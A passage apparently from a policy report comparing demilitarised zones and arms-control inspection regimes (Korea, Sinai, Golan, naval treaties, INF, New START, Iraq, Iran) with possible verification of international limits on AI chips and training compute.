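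Despite all this, no army has crossed the strip in force since 1953. It is hard to say how much the zone has contributed to this, because large armies face each other on either side and the United States has troops in the South and has promised to defend it. The zone may still reduce the risk of an accidental war. GCSP's *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), a policy brief from a Geneva security institute, describes reducing that risk as one of the main purposes of such zones and applies its analysis to Korea.

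#### The ban on new weapons

Paragraph 13(d) of the armistice limited the quantity of weapons throughout Korea. Each side could replace a worn-out weapon only with another "of the same effectiveness and type", piece for piece, as Time's *The End of 13D* explained in 1957. Replacements had to come through named ports of entry, where the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission's inspectors, from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, would check them. The commission also had to investigate reported violations elsewhere. According to the historian Gabriel Jonsson, it sent its findings to the armistice commission, which passed them to the opposing commanders.

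The commission could easily deadlock over whether a violation had taken place or whether to investigate one, because each side had chosen half the members. The UN Command, which led the forces fighting for the South, had chosen Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side had chosen its communist allies Poland and Czechoslovakia.

The ports were another weak point. Time reported that the North was soon building railway lines around them so that weapons could enter uninspected. Time was plainly partisan, and the American officials who made similar accusations had their own reasons for wanting to end the ban. But the Swedish and Swiss governments had also lost faith in the inspections and wanted to withdraw. The UN Command made the teams leave the southern ports in June 1956, and inspections ended on both sides.

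A year later, the UN Command announced it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d). According to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Command's representative said this would last until the North restored the military balance and showed it was willing to comply. The northern side accused the Americans of turning South Korea into a base for atomic warfare. The United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea in early 1958.

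Changes in technology had made the rule harder to follow. Jet aircraft were replacing propeller ones, and by 1957 the United States no longer made many of the types it had used in the war, so exact replacements were getting hard to find. A limit on AI chips that named particular models would become outdated in the same way. Inspectors who counted chips only at factories or ports would also miss any that arrived by an undeclared route, as happened with the Korean railways.

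### Sinai

#### From ceasefire to early-warning stations

In October 1973, Egypt launched a surprise attack across the Suez Canal on Israeli forces in Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had captured in 1967. Israel afterwards feared another such attack, while Egypt feared that Israel would never leave. Sinai is well suited to a demilitarised zone that addresses both fears, because it is mostly desert and the canal is roughly 200 kilometres from the Israeli border. An armoured column averaging 15 kilometres an hour would need more than 13 hours to cross that distance, even unopposed.

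Egypt and Israel began with a much narrower arrangement. In January 1974 they agreed to separate their armies, put UN troops between them, and limit the forces on either side. A second agreement, in September 1975, moved Israeli forces further east, behind the Mitla and Giddi passes, which any large army would probably have to use. It allowed each army 8,000 personnel, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces in the limited-force area on its side of the new buffer.

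Israel was reluctant to give up its view of the Egyptian army, so the agreement provided several layers of warning. Egypt and Israel could each run one surveillance station, with up to 250 staff, to look for preparations deep in the other's territory. American civilians ran three smaller watch stations in and around the passes. Fields of unattended sensors detected vibration, sound, magnetic disturbance and body heat. When a sensor registered something, an operator tried to confirm it by sight. The Americans also checked who went in and out of the Egyptian and Israeli stations, and they had to tell both governments and the UN if any armed forces moved into the passes.

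This design let each government trust its own station for the most important warnings instead of relying entirely on foreigners. Because both governments received the same American reports, neither could easily exaggerate or deny a violation. The system operated from early 1976 until January 1980, when Israel's withdrawal under the peace treaty made it unnecessary. It probably helped build the confidence behind that treaty, but President Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 and American mediation mattered at least as much.

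#### The four zones of 1979

Under the peace treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to return all of Sinai, and Egypt agreed to restrict its forces there. The treaty's security annex divided the area into four zones and restricted Egypt most tightly next to the border.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, nearest the canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 personnel and 230 tanks |
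| B | Central Sinai | Four lightly armed Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the Israeli border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police and international observers |
| D | A narrow strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel and no tanks |

Egypt also could not fly combat aircraft over Zones B and C. The ban included reconnaissance aircraft, according to *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, from the Israeli research institute INSS.

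An observer can check most of these limits without learning much about what the permitted forces are planning. For example, a tank in Zone C is a violation whatever its crew intends. The zones also partly avoided the one-sidedness that Germany had complained about in the Rhineland. Israel accepted limits on its own soil, although Zone D is only a few kilometres wide and Egypt's zones cover the whole peninsula. In return, Israel withdrew from Egyptian territory in stages as the limits took effect.

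#### The Multinational Force and Observers

Egypt and Israel had good reason to worry about who would monitor their 1979 peace treaty. In May 1967 Egypt had asked the UN to remove its peacekeepers from Sinai. The UN agreed, and war broke out less than three weeks later. The treaty therefore barred either country from having the new observers removed on its own. It also called for UN forces, even though many Arab states opposed the treaty and the Soviet Union could veto a force in the Security Council.

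On the day of the signing, President Carter promised both leaders in writing that the United States would arrange an alternative if the UN could not act. *Origins*, by the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), recounts that everyone involved already understood that the Security Council might refuse. In May 1981 the Council's president confirmed that it could not agree. Egypt and Israel then created the MFO as an independent organisation outside the UN. It started work on 25 April 1982, the day Israel completed its withdrawal.

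The MFO's *Protocol* requires the force to staff checkpoints and observation posts, patrol Zone C, and help keep the Strait of Tiran open to shipping. The force also verifies compliance with the limits at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks. A government that sees something suspicious can therefore have it investigated quickly without making a public accusation. The MFO reports its findings to both governments but has no power to punish violations. The governments then try to settle the matter between themselves.

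#### Changes by consent

The 1979 limits suited a time when Israel worried mainly about the Egyptian army. As Israel prepared to leave Gaza in 2005, both countries became more worried about smugglers and militants, so they agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards along the Gaza border, in a zone where the treaty allows only police. According to the MFO's *Our Mission*, the force began monitoring those guards on 1 September 2005, and Egypt and Israel amended the arrangement in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

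During the Egyptian uprising of 2011, Israel let Egypt send soldiers into parts of Sinai where their peace treaty bars Egyptian troops. It later agreed to much larger deployments, including tanks and aircraft, as Egypt fought an insurgency in the north of the peninsula. The treaty text is therefore no longer a good guide to the forces Egypt is allowed to have there.

This flexibility has probably helped the agreement survive, since Egypt might otherwise have had to choose between breaking the treaty and losing control of its own territory. But it has also made violations harder to recognise. When a tank appears in Zone C, observers can't tell whether it should be there unless they know what the two governments have agreed, sometimes in private. In 2025 Israeli officials publicly complained that Egypt had built up its forces and installations in Sinai beyond what Israel had approved. Egypt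 replied that the forces were securing its borders and that it had kept to the treaty. The arrangement is under strain, but both governments still recognise the treaty, and neither has asked the MFO to leave.

The United States helped to create the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), contributes troops and money to it, and has given Egypt and Israel large amounts of military aid since 1979, so either country would risk its relations with Washington by abandoning the limits. Sinai is the best example of a checkable limit between former enemies, but it does not show that checks would have been enough without American support.

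### The Golan Heights

In October 1973 Syria and Egypt attacked Israel at the same time. Syria attacked on the Golan Heights, a plateau that Israel had captured from it in 1967, and Israel's counter-attack brought the outskirts of Damascus within range of Israeli artillery. Israel and Syria therefore each had recent reason to fear a sudden advance by the other. In May 1974 they agreed to separate their armies, without making peace or settling who owned the plateau.

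Their agreement created a demilitarised strip, the area of separation, supervised by a UN force, UNDOF. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Mandate of UN Disengagement Observer Force for Six Months* (2026) describes an area of limitation on each side of the strip, where each army may keep only restricted forces. These areas extend 25 kilometres from the strip, and the rules are strictest closest to it. UNDOF used to inspect them every two weeks. The arrangement worked well for decades, even though the two governments remained enemies, and the line stayed among the quietest in the region until Syria's civil war.

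The war made the zone harder to supervise from 2011. Armed groups fought inside it and kidnapped peacekeepers, and in 2014 UNDOF moved most of its people to the Israeli side. Syrian soldiers also entered the zone. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Guterres Warns Against Dangers of Escalation on Disengagement Agreement* reports that the UN secretary-general complained of their "continued presence", since only UNDOF should have been there.

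On 8 December 2024, rebels overthrew the Syrian government, and Israeli forces entered the area of separation the same day. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, declared that the 1974 agreement had collapsed because Syrian troops had abandoned their positions. Israeli officials presented the move as a temporary defence against armed groups, but the United Nations reported it as a violation of the agreement. By November 2025 Israel was maintaining and reinforcing ten positions on the Syrian side, according to the *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. In January 2026 the UN's head of peacekeeping called for UNDOF to be the only military presence in the area again.

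Israel and Syria have been discussing a new arrangement. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that in February the Syrian foreign minister described the talks as limited to the land Israel has occupied since December 2024, excluding the rest of the Golan. The Security Council has extended UNDOF's mandate to the end of 2026, so UN soldiers are still supervising the buffer zone while Israeli troops are inside it.

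For fifty years, Israel and Syria each had a government on the other side that could order troops back and answer for violations. When the Syrian state collapsed, Israel lost that counterpart, and UN monitors' reports could not replace it. The new Syrian government was also too weak to do much to punish Israel for moving into the demilitarised zone. A limit can therefore fail because one side changes abruptly, even if neither side had planned to break it.

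### What the statistics show

These histories cannot show whether the zones themselves kept the peace. Egypt and Israel may have stopped fighting because they were tired of it. A better test is to compare many ceasefires, with and without zones, to see which lasted.

The best-known statistical study is Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), which covers 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. Fortna split wars with several participants into pairs of main opponents, so one war can supply more than one ceasefire. For each ceasefire, she recorded which measures the two sides adopted, such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. She also combined the measures into an overall score for the agreement's strength.

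She then used hazard analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the risk that war resumes in a given period, among pairs of states that have stayed at peace until then. In a simplified form, the model is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the risk at time $t$ without a zone, $x$ is 1 if there is a zone and 0 if there isn't, and $\beta$ measures the effect of the zone. If $\beta$ is negative, zones go with a lower risk of war. A modest change in the risk can add up over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ceasefire without a zone has a 1% chance of failing each month. It has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years ($0.99^{120}$). If a zone halved the monthly risk, that chance would rise to about 55%.

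Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeeping, joint commissions and explicit guarantees from third parties. She took account of other conditions that might affect the chance of peace, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how the two sides compared in strength.

#### Do the easy cases get zones?

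In *Peace Time*, a later book that combines statistics with case studies, Fortna concludes that states usually put more effort into their agreements when peace is hardest to achieve. This counters the objection that states agree to zones when they already expect peace, so that the zones get credit for peace that would have happened anyway.

An invented example of 100 ceasefires shows why this matters. Half are between bitter rivals and half are between states with little left to fight about. Zones help both groups, cutting the share that return to war from 60% to 40% among the bitter rivals and from 20% to 10% among the calmer pairs. In both versions below, 50 of the 100 ceasefires have zones, but the zones go to different pairs.

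| Who gets the zones | War returns with a zone | War returns without a zone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 calmer pairs and 10 bitter ones | 16% | 52% |
| 10 calmer pairs and 40 bitter ones | 34% | 28% |

A simple comparison exaggerates the benefit of zones in the first row and makes them look harmful in the second, even though they help every pair that has one. So if hard cases get most of the zones, as Fortna believes, any bias in her results should make zones look less useful than they are.

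Her reply is strong, but it depends on how well researchers can tell a hard case from an easy one. They can measure battle deaths and the size of armies, but not easily whether two leaders have privately decided never to fight again. Such a decision could lead the leaders to accept a zone and also to keep the peace. Egypt and Israel after 1977 may be an example, since by the measurable factors they looked like very dangerous rivals.

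Werner and Yuen (2005) challenge her result in *Making and Keeping Peace*. They accept that monitoring and penalties can encourage cooperation, but argue that peace depends heavily on whether the terms still match what each side thinks it could win by fighting. Their evidence suggests that ceasefires are more fragile when outsiders pressed the two sides to stop before the fighting had shown which was stronger. This fits Fearon's bargaining theory. Sinai is an awkward case for their argument because the superpowers pressed Egypt and Israel hard to stop in 1973 and the peace has lasted, although the two sides replaced the first ceasefire terms with much better ones.

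Chiba (2015) describes the evidence for strong agreements as mixed and raises two statistical problems. The first is that the prospects for peace influence how strong an agreement the parties sign, so Chiba estimates the two together instead of treating the agreement as given. The second is that an agreement's effect may change over time, so Chiba allows it to vary. The strength of an agreement should matter little just after a war, when former enemies still roughly agree on what another war would bring. If so, a demilitarised zone would matter more in later years, as their beliefs diverge and one of them starts to wonder whether it could win.

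The data limit what these studies can show. The sample of forty-eight ceasefires is small, and the same rivals appear in it repeatedly, especially Israel and its neighbours, and India and Pakistan. The studies also measure whether war resumed, not whether the states kept to the limit or felt reassured by it. Korea therefore counts as a success despite the tunnels and guard posts.

### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

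States tend to choose land they can do without when they agree to demilitarise. Sinai is mostly desert, and few people live in Åland or in the Golan strip. The Rhineland was much more valuable. Germany accepted a limit there only after losing a war, and broke it within two decades. These cases therefore provide little evidence about limits on things that a powerful, undefeated state considers central to its economy and its future. Both Washington and Beijing see advanced chips that way.

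In the Rhineland in 1936 and on the Golan in 2024, the world knew about the breach almost immediately, but nobody able to reverse it was willing to do so. Korea's ban on new weapons was the only limit that failed largely because inspectors couldn't see enough. It was also the only one that required them to count things arriving from abroad. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that better monitoring would have saved a limit on numbers more easily than a limit on territory.

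Outside involvement makes it harder to say how much reassurance came from the limits themselves. American soldiers help deter an attack in Korea, and American money and diplomacy support the arrangement in Sinai. When Britain would not back France in 1936, the Rhineland zone ended without a fight. These states relied on a protector as well as on whatever they could learn by watching their rival. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such help, because no third country is strong enough to make either of them comply.

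## Inspection records: limits on weapons and materials

An agreement that limits weapons, or the materials for making them, resembles a cap on AI chips more closely than a demilitarised zone does. In both cases, factories can make more of the limited item, and its owner can move or hide it. Outsiders' success in checking such agreements has depended heavily on what they were looking for. A battleship is hard to hide, but an underground nuclear test can be mistaken for an earthquake, and enough uranium for several bombs fits in a truck.

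### Battleships and Pacific bases, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were straining their budgets to build battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 large warships, some of them still under construction. In February 1922 five powers signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each navy's largest ships.

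| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty also limited single ships, to 35,000 tons for a battleship and 10,000 for a cruiser.

Japan's quota of battleships was 60% of the American one, though many Japanese naval officers had insisted on 70%. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the treaty also restricted bases in the Pacific. The United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam. Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong, and Japan made it for Taiwan and several other island groups. An American fleet sailing against Japan would therefore have had no strong base west of Hawaii, so Japan needed fewer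 ships.

The treaty had no inspectors. Nobody built an extra battleship in secret, and probably nobody could have. Governments instead cheated on the weight of their ships, which is hard to judge from the quayside. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British dockyard discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan announced a class of cruisers with 15 guns each on only 8,500 tons, and Britain's chief naval constructor reportedly concluded that the Japanese were lying about the weight. He was right, and the ships were also dangerously top-heavy. The Italian violation was discovered by accident, and the Japanese one because the published figures were physically implausible. Neither changed the balance of power much.

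The lack of inspectors may have done more harm in the islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate, such as the Marshalls and the Carolines. The mandate banned fortifications, but Japan discouraged foreign visitors, and American officers suspected it was hiding bases. A US Marine officer, Earl Ellis, died in Palau in 1923 while scouting for them. Historians have since found little military construction in the islands before the late 1930s, so Japan was probably complying for most of that time without being believed.

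Japan, which resented its lower quota, ended the treaty openly by giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. It then built the two largest battleships in history behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated them for years. But the first did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice.

### Underground nuclear tests, 1963

By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban nuclear tests, and much of their remaining disagreement was about underground explosions. Daley notes that seismologists could not always tell these from earthquakes. An inspection would have let foreigners visit the site of a suspicious tremor to look for drilling equipment or traces of radioactivity. The Americans had once asked for 20 inspections a year but came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

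In an invented example, 60 tremors a year look suspicious, three of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have about a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 32% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even three inspections would have made a cheating state worry about being caught, though seven would still have missed some tests.

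American opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Daley describes this as a real technique whose practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose assumptions that made cheating look easier, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to dig.

The Soviet government said that the inspections were a cover for espionage. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors travelling around the country would have discovered how weak its forces were, which might have encouraged an American attack. He had boasted for years about Soviet missiles, but the United States had several times as many that could reach the other side. His fear, which had little to do with whether he meant to cheat, is a good example of the transparency-security trade-off.

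The treaty the superpowers signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because they couldn't be seen in the same way. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

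The science eventually improved as an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's monitoring network, with 337 planned facilities, has detected every announced North Korean test. Despite this progress in verification, the treaty still lacks the political support to enter into force, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

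### Missiles and factory gates, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because finding one banned missile proves a violation.

Each government began by giving the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the listed sites in the summer of 1988 to check the numbers. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. Once an inspection team named a site, its hosts had nine hours to take the team there.

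The inspectors also had to make sure that no factory was producing new banned missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20, and still made a permitted intercontinental missile that looked very similar from outside. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans installed an X-ray machine that could examine part of a missile inside its canister. In March 1990 the plant sent out several missiles without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides hadn't agreed on how to use the machine. The two sides resolved the dispute within weeks.

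The lists were a weakness because inspectors mainly checked what the other side had declared. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, one of the banned types. Moscow had supplied them before the treaty and had not mentioned them. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. An inventory of AI chips could have the same gap if it left out chips that a state had already placed with an ally.

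On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and from then on each side relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how he thought Russia had disguised the testing. Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

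Russia said that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, and put one on display in January 2019. American officials stayed away because looking at a parked missile doesn't show how far it can fly. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

A developer could disguise a forbidden training run in a similar way, by dividing it among several companies or countries so that every piece stayed below the threshold. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution. Monitors might see every cluster and still not realise that the clusters were training the same model.

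#### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not deployed (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts covered first to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

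The inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they were still observing the caps, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Each side could still use satellites to count silos and submarines, but neither could look inside a missile to count its warheads.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks took place. But six months after the treaty expired there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как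 американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In December there were still no negotiations.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which might be a small sign of flexibility.

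Trump complained that Russia was "grossly violating" New START. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also objected that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, citing China's build-up. China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. A limit between two rivals becomes less attractive to both as a third state catches up, even if each can verify the other's compliance well.

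### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than those under the INF Treaty. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, took charge of the nuclear disarmament, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. In principle, their teams could go anywhere at any time. Sanctions would stay in place until the inspectors were satisfied.

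The IAEA had inspected Iraq's main nuclear centre regularly before the Gulf War and noticed nothing wrong, because its inspectors went only to the buildings Iraq had declared. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy leaving a military base while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The trucks carried calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Western intelligence agencies had missed the calutrons, partly because they thought the technology was obsolete. In September another team found documents describing a bomb programme. When the inspectors refused to give the documents back, Iraqi troops held the team in a car park for four days.

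UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and about 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. It also accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, because inspectors could compare Iraq's claims with Soviet export records.

Inspectors took much longer to uncover the biological weapons. They visited the main production plant, al-Hakam, in 1991 and did not recognise it. Iraq later said that the plant made animal feed. The evidence came from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the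 weapons programmes, defected the following month. Even the most intrusive inspections of modern times needed four years, trade records and a defection to expose a programme that used ordinary industrial equipment.

Inspectors also struggled to confirm that banned items were gone. Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, without witnesses, and kept poor records. UNSCOM could not tell destroyed weapons from hidden ones, so suspicion remained long after most of the weapons were gone. In 2004, after the US invasion, American investigators concluded that no significant stocks had remained. A government that wants its rival to believe it has scrapped chips would be wise to let the rival observe their destruction.

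Iraq accused the inspectors of spying for the United States, which was partly true. UNSCOM had few staff of its own and depended on governments to lend it experts, equipment and intelligence. By the mid-1990s it was listening to Iraqi security forces' radio traffic to learn how they hid things. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this work to eavesdrop for its own purposes. The same recordings could help someone find a missile or plan the coup that Saddam Hussein feared. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Some of the targets were connected with Saddam's security.

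Staffing could create a similar weakness in an AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that could not afford its own experts would have to borrow them from governments or companies, giving the inspected state good reason to question whom they worked for.

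### Iran's uranium, 2015 to 2026

#### How the caps lengthened breakout time

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 is the best example of negotiators designing a limit around breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Iran insisted that it had a right to enrich uranium, so the deal restricted enrichment instead of banning it. The United States and its partners wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year.

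Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure their effort in separative work units (SWU):

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in them. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, it takes about 5,360 SWU to make that much from natural uranium, but only about 1,920 SWU from uranium already enriched to 3.67%. Nearly two-thirds of the work is therefore done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for a power station.

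The deal's three main caps allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium), and enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly 10,000 were running, and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The breakout times below assume that each old centrifuge produces 0.9 SWU a year.

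| | Plenty of 3.67% uranium | Stockpile capped at 203 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 centrifuges** | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| **5,060 centrifuges** | 5.1 months | 11.6 months |

The stockpile cap helps because a bomb needs about 740 kg of 3.67% uranium, so Iran would have had to make most of that from natural uranium. With only one of the two caps, Iran would have needed well under a year to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. These rough figures are close to the Obama administration's estimates of two to three months before the deal and about a year after it. The rough figures leave out the time to rearrange the centrifuges and build a weapon, and the possibility that Iran would bring stored centrifuges back into use.

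The cap on enrichment level mattered just as much. If Iran had been allowed to keep the same 203 kg at 20%, its breakout time would have been about six weeks, even with only 5,060 centrifuges. This is one reason a cap on the number of AI chips might not be enough. A state with a partly trained model would need much less computing to finish training it, just as a state with 20% uranium has already done most of the enrichment work.

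These estimates assume that Iran would use its declared sites, where the IAEA had seals, cameras and inspectors. The agency also monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, to make a secret plant harder to supply. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, the deal gave it up to 24 days to admit inspectors before it was in breach. Because the breakout time was about a year, that delay still left the other governments months to respond.

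#### The collapse of the deal

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. The United States left the deal anyway in May 2018, arguing that it expired too soon and ignored Iran's missiles and regional activities, and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, restricted the inspectors in February 2021, and started enriching to 60% that April. It did most of this openly, to pressure the other governments.

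By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb needs about 42 kg of uranium at that level, so Iran had enough for ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the same number in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Enriching the uranium further for one bomb would take only about 126 separative work units (SWU), or ten days' work for the 5,060 old centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal had allowed.

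Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to its latest report, published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. But European governments restored UN sanctions later that month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

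Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 the IAEA could not locate the uranium enriched to 60% or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September and no other site. The agency has never inspected an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, and does not know exactly where it is. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors were due to go there on the day the bombing began.

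The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Council is unlikely to respond because Russia and China can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, the two countries joined Iran in demanding an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks before verification resumes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not ask for inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports.

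Iran has also revived the charge of espionage, accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. In November, when Washington offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran warned that the money could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Nobody has shown that inspectors picked the targets, and Iran has an obvious interest in making the accusation while it conceals its uranium. But Iran did declare its main enrichment sites and let inspectors in, and those sites were then bombed. Eslami says Iran builds underground because of the threat of attack, not for secrecy. Either way, bombing inspected sites gives governments a reason to build where inspectors and satellites can see less.

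### Inspections that nobody asks for

Most of the inspections under these agreements were routine or came from a quota that both sides expected to use. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which one state formally accuses another and demands to see a particular site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, say that states tend not to use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, but they give no figures for this.

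The strongest evidence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. It allows any member to demand an inspection, called a challenge inspection, anywhere in another member's territory, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, announced its 1,000th inspection in July 2001, and the following month it announced that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States. As far as the public record shows, no member has ever requested a real one.

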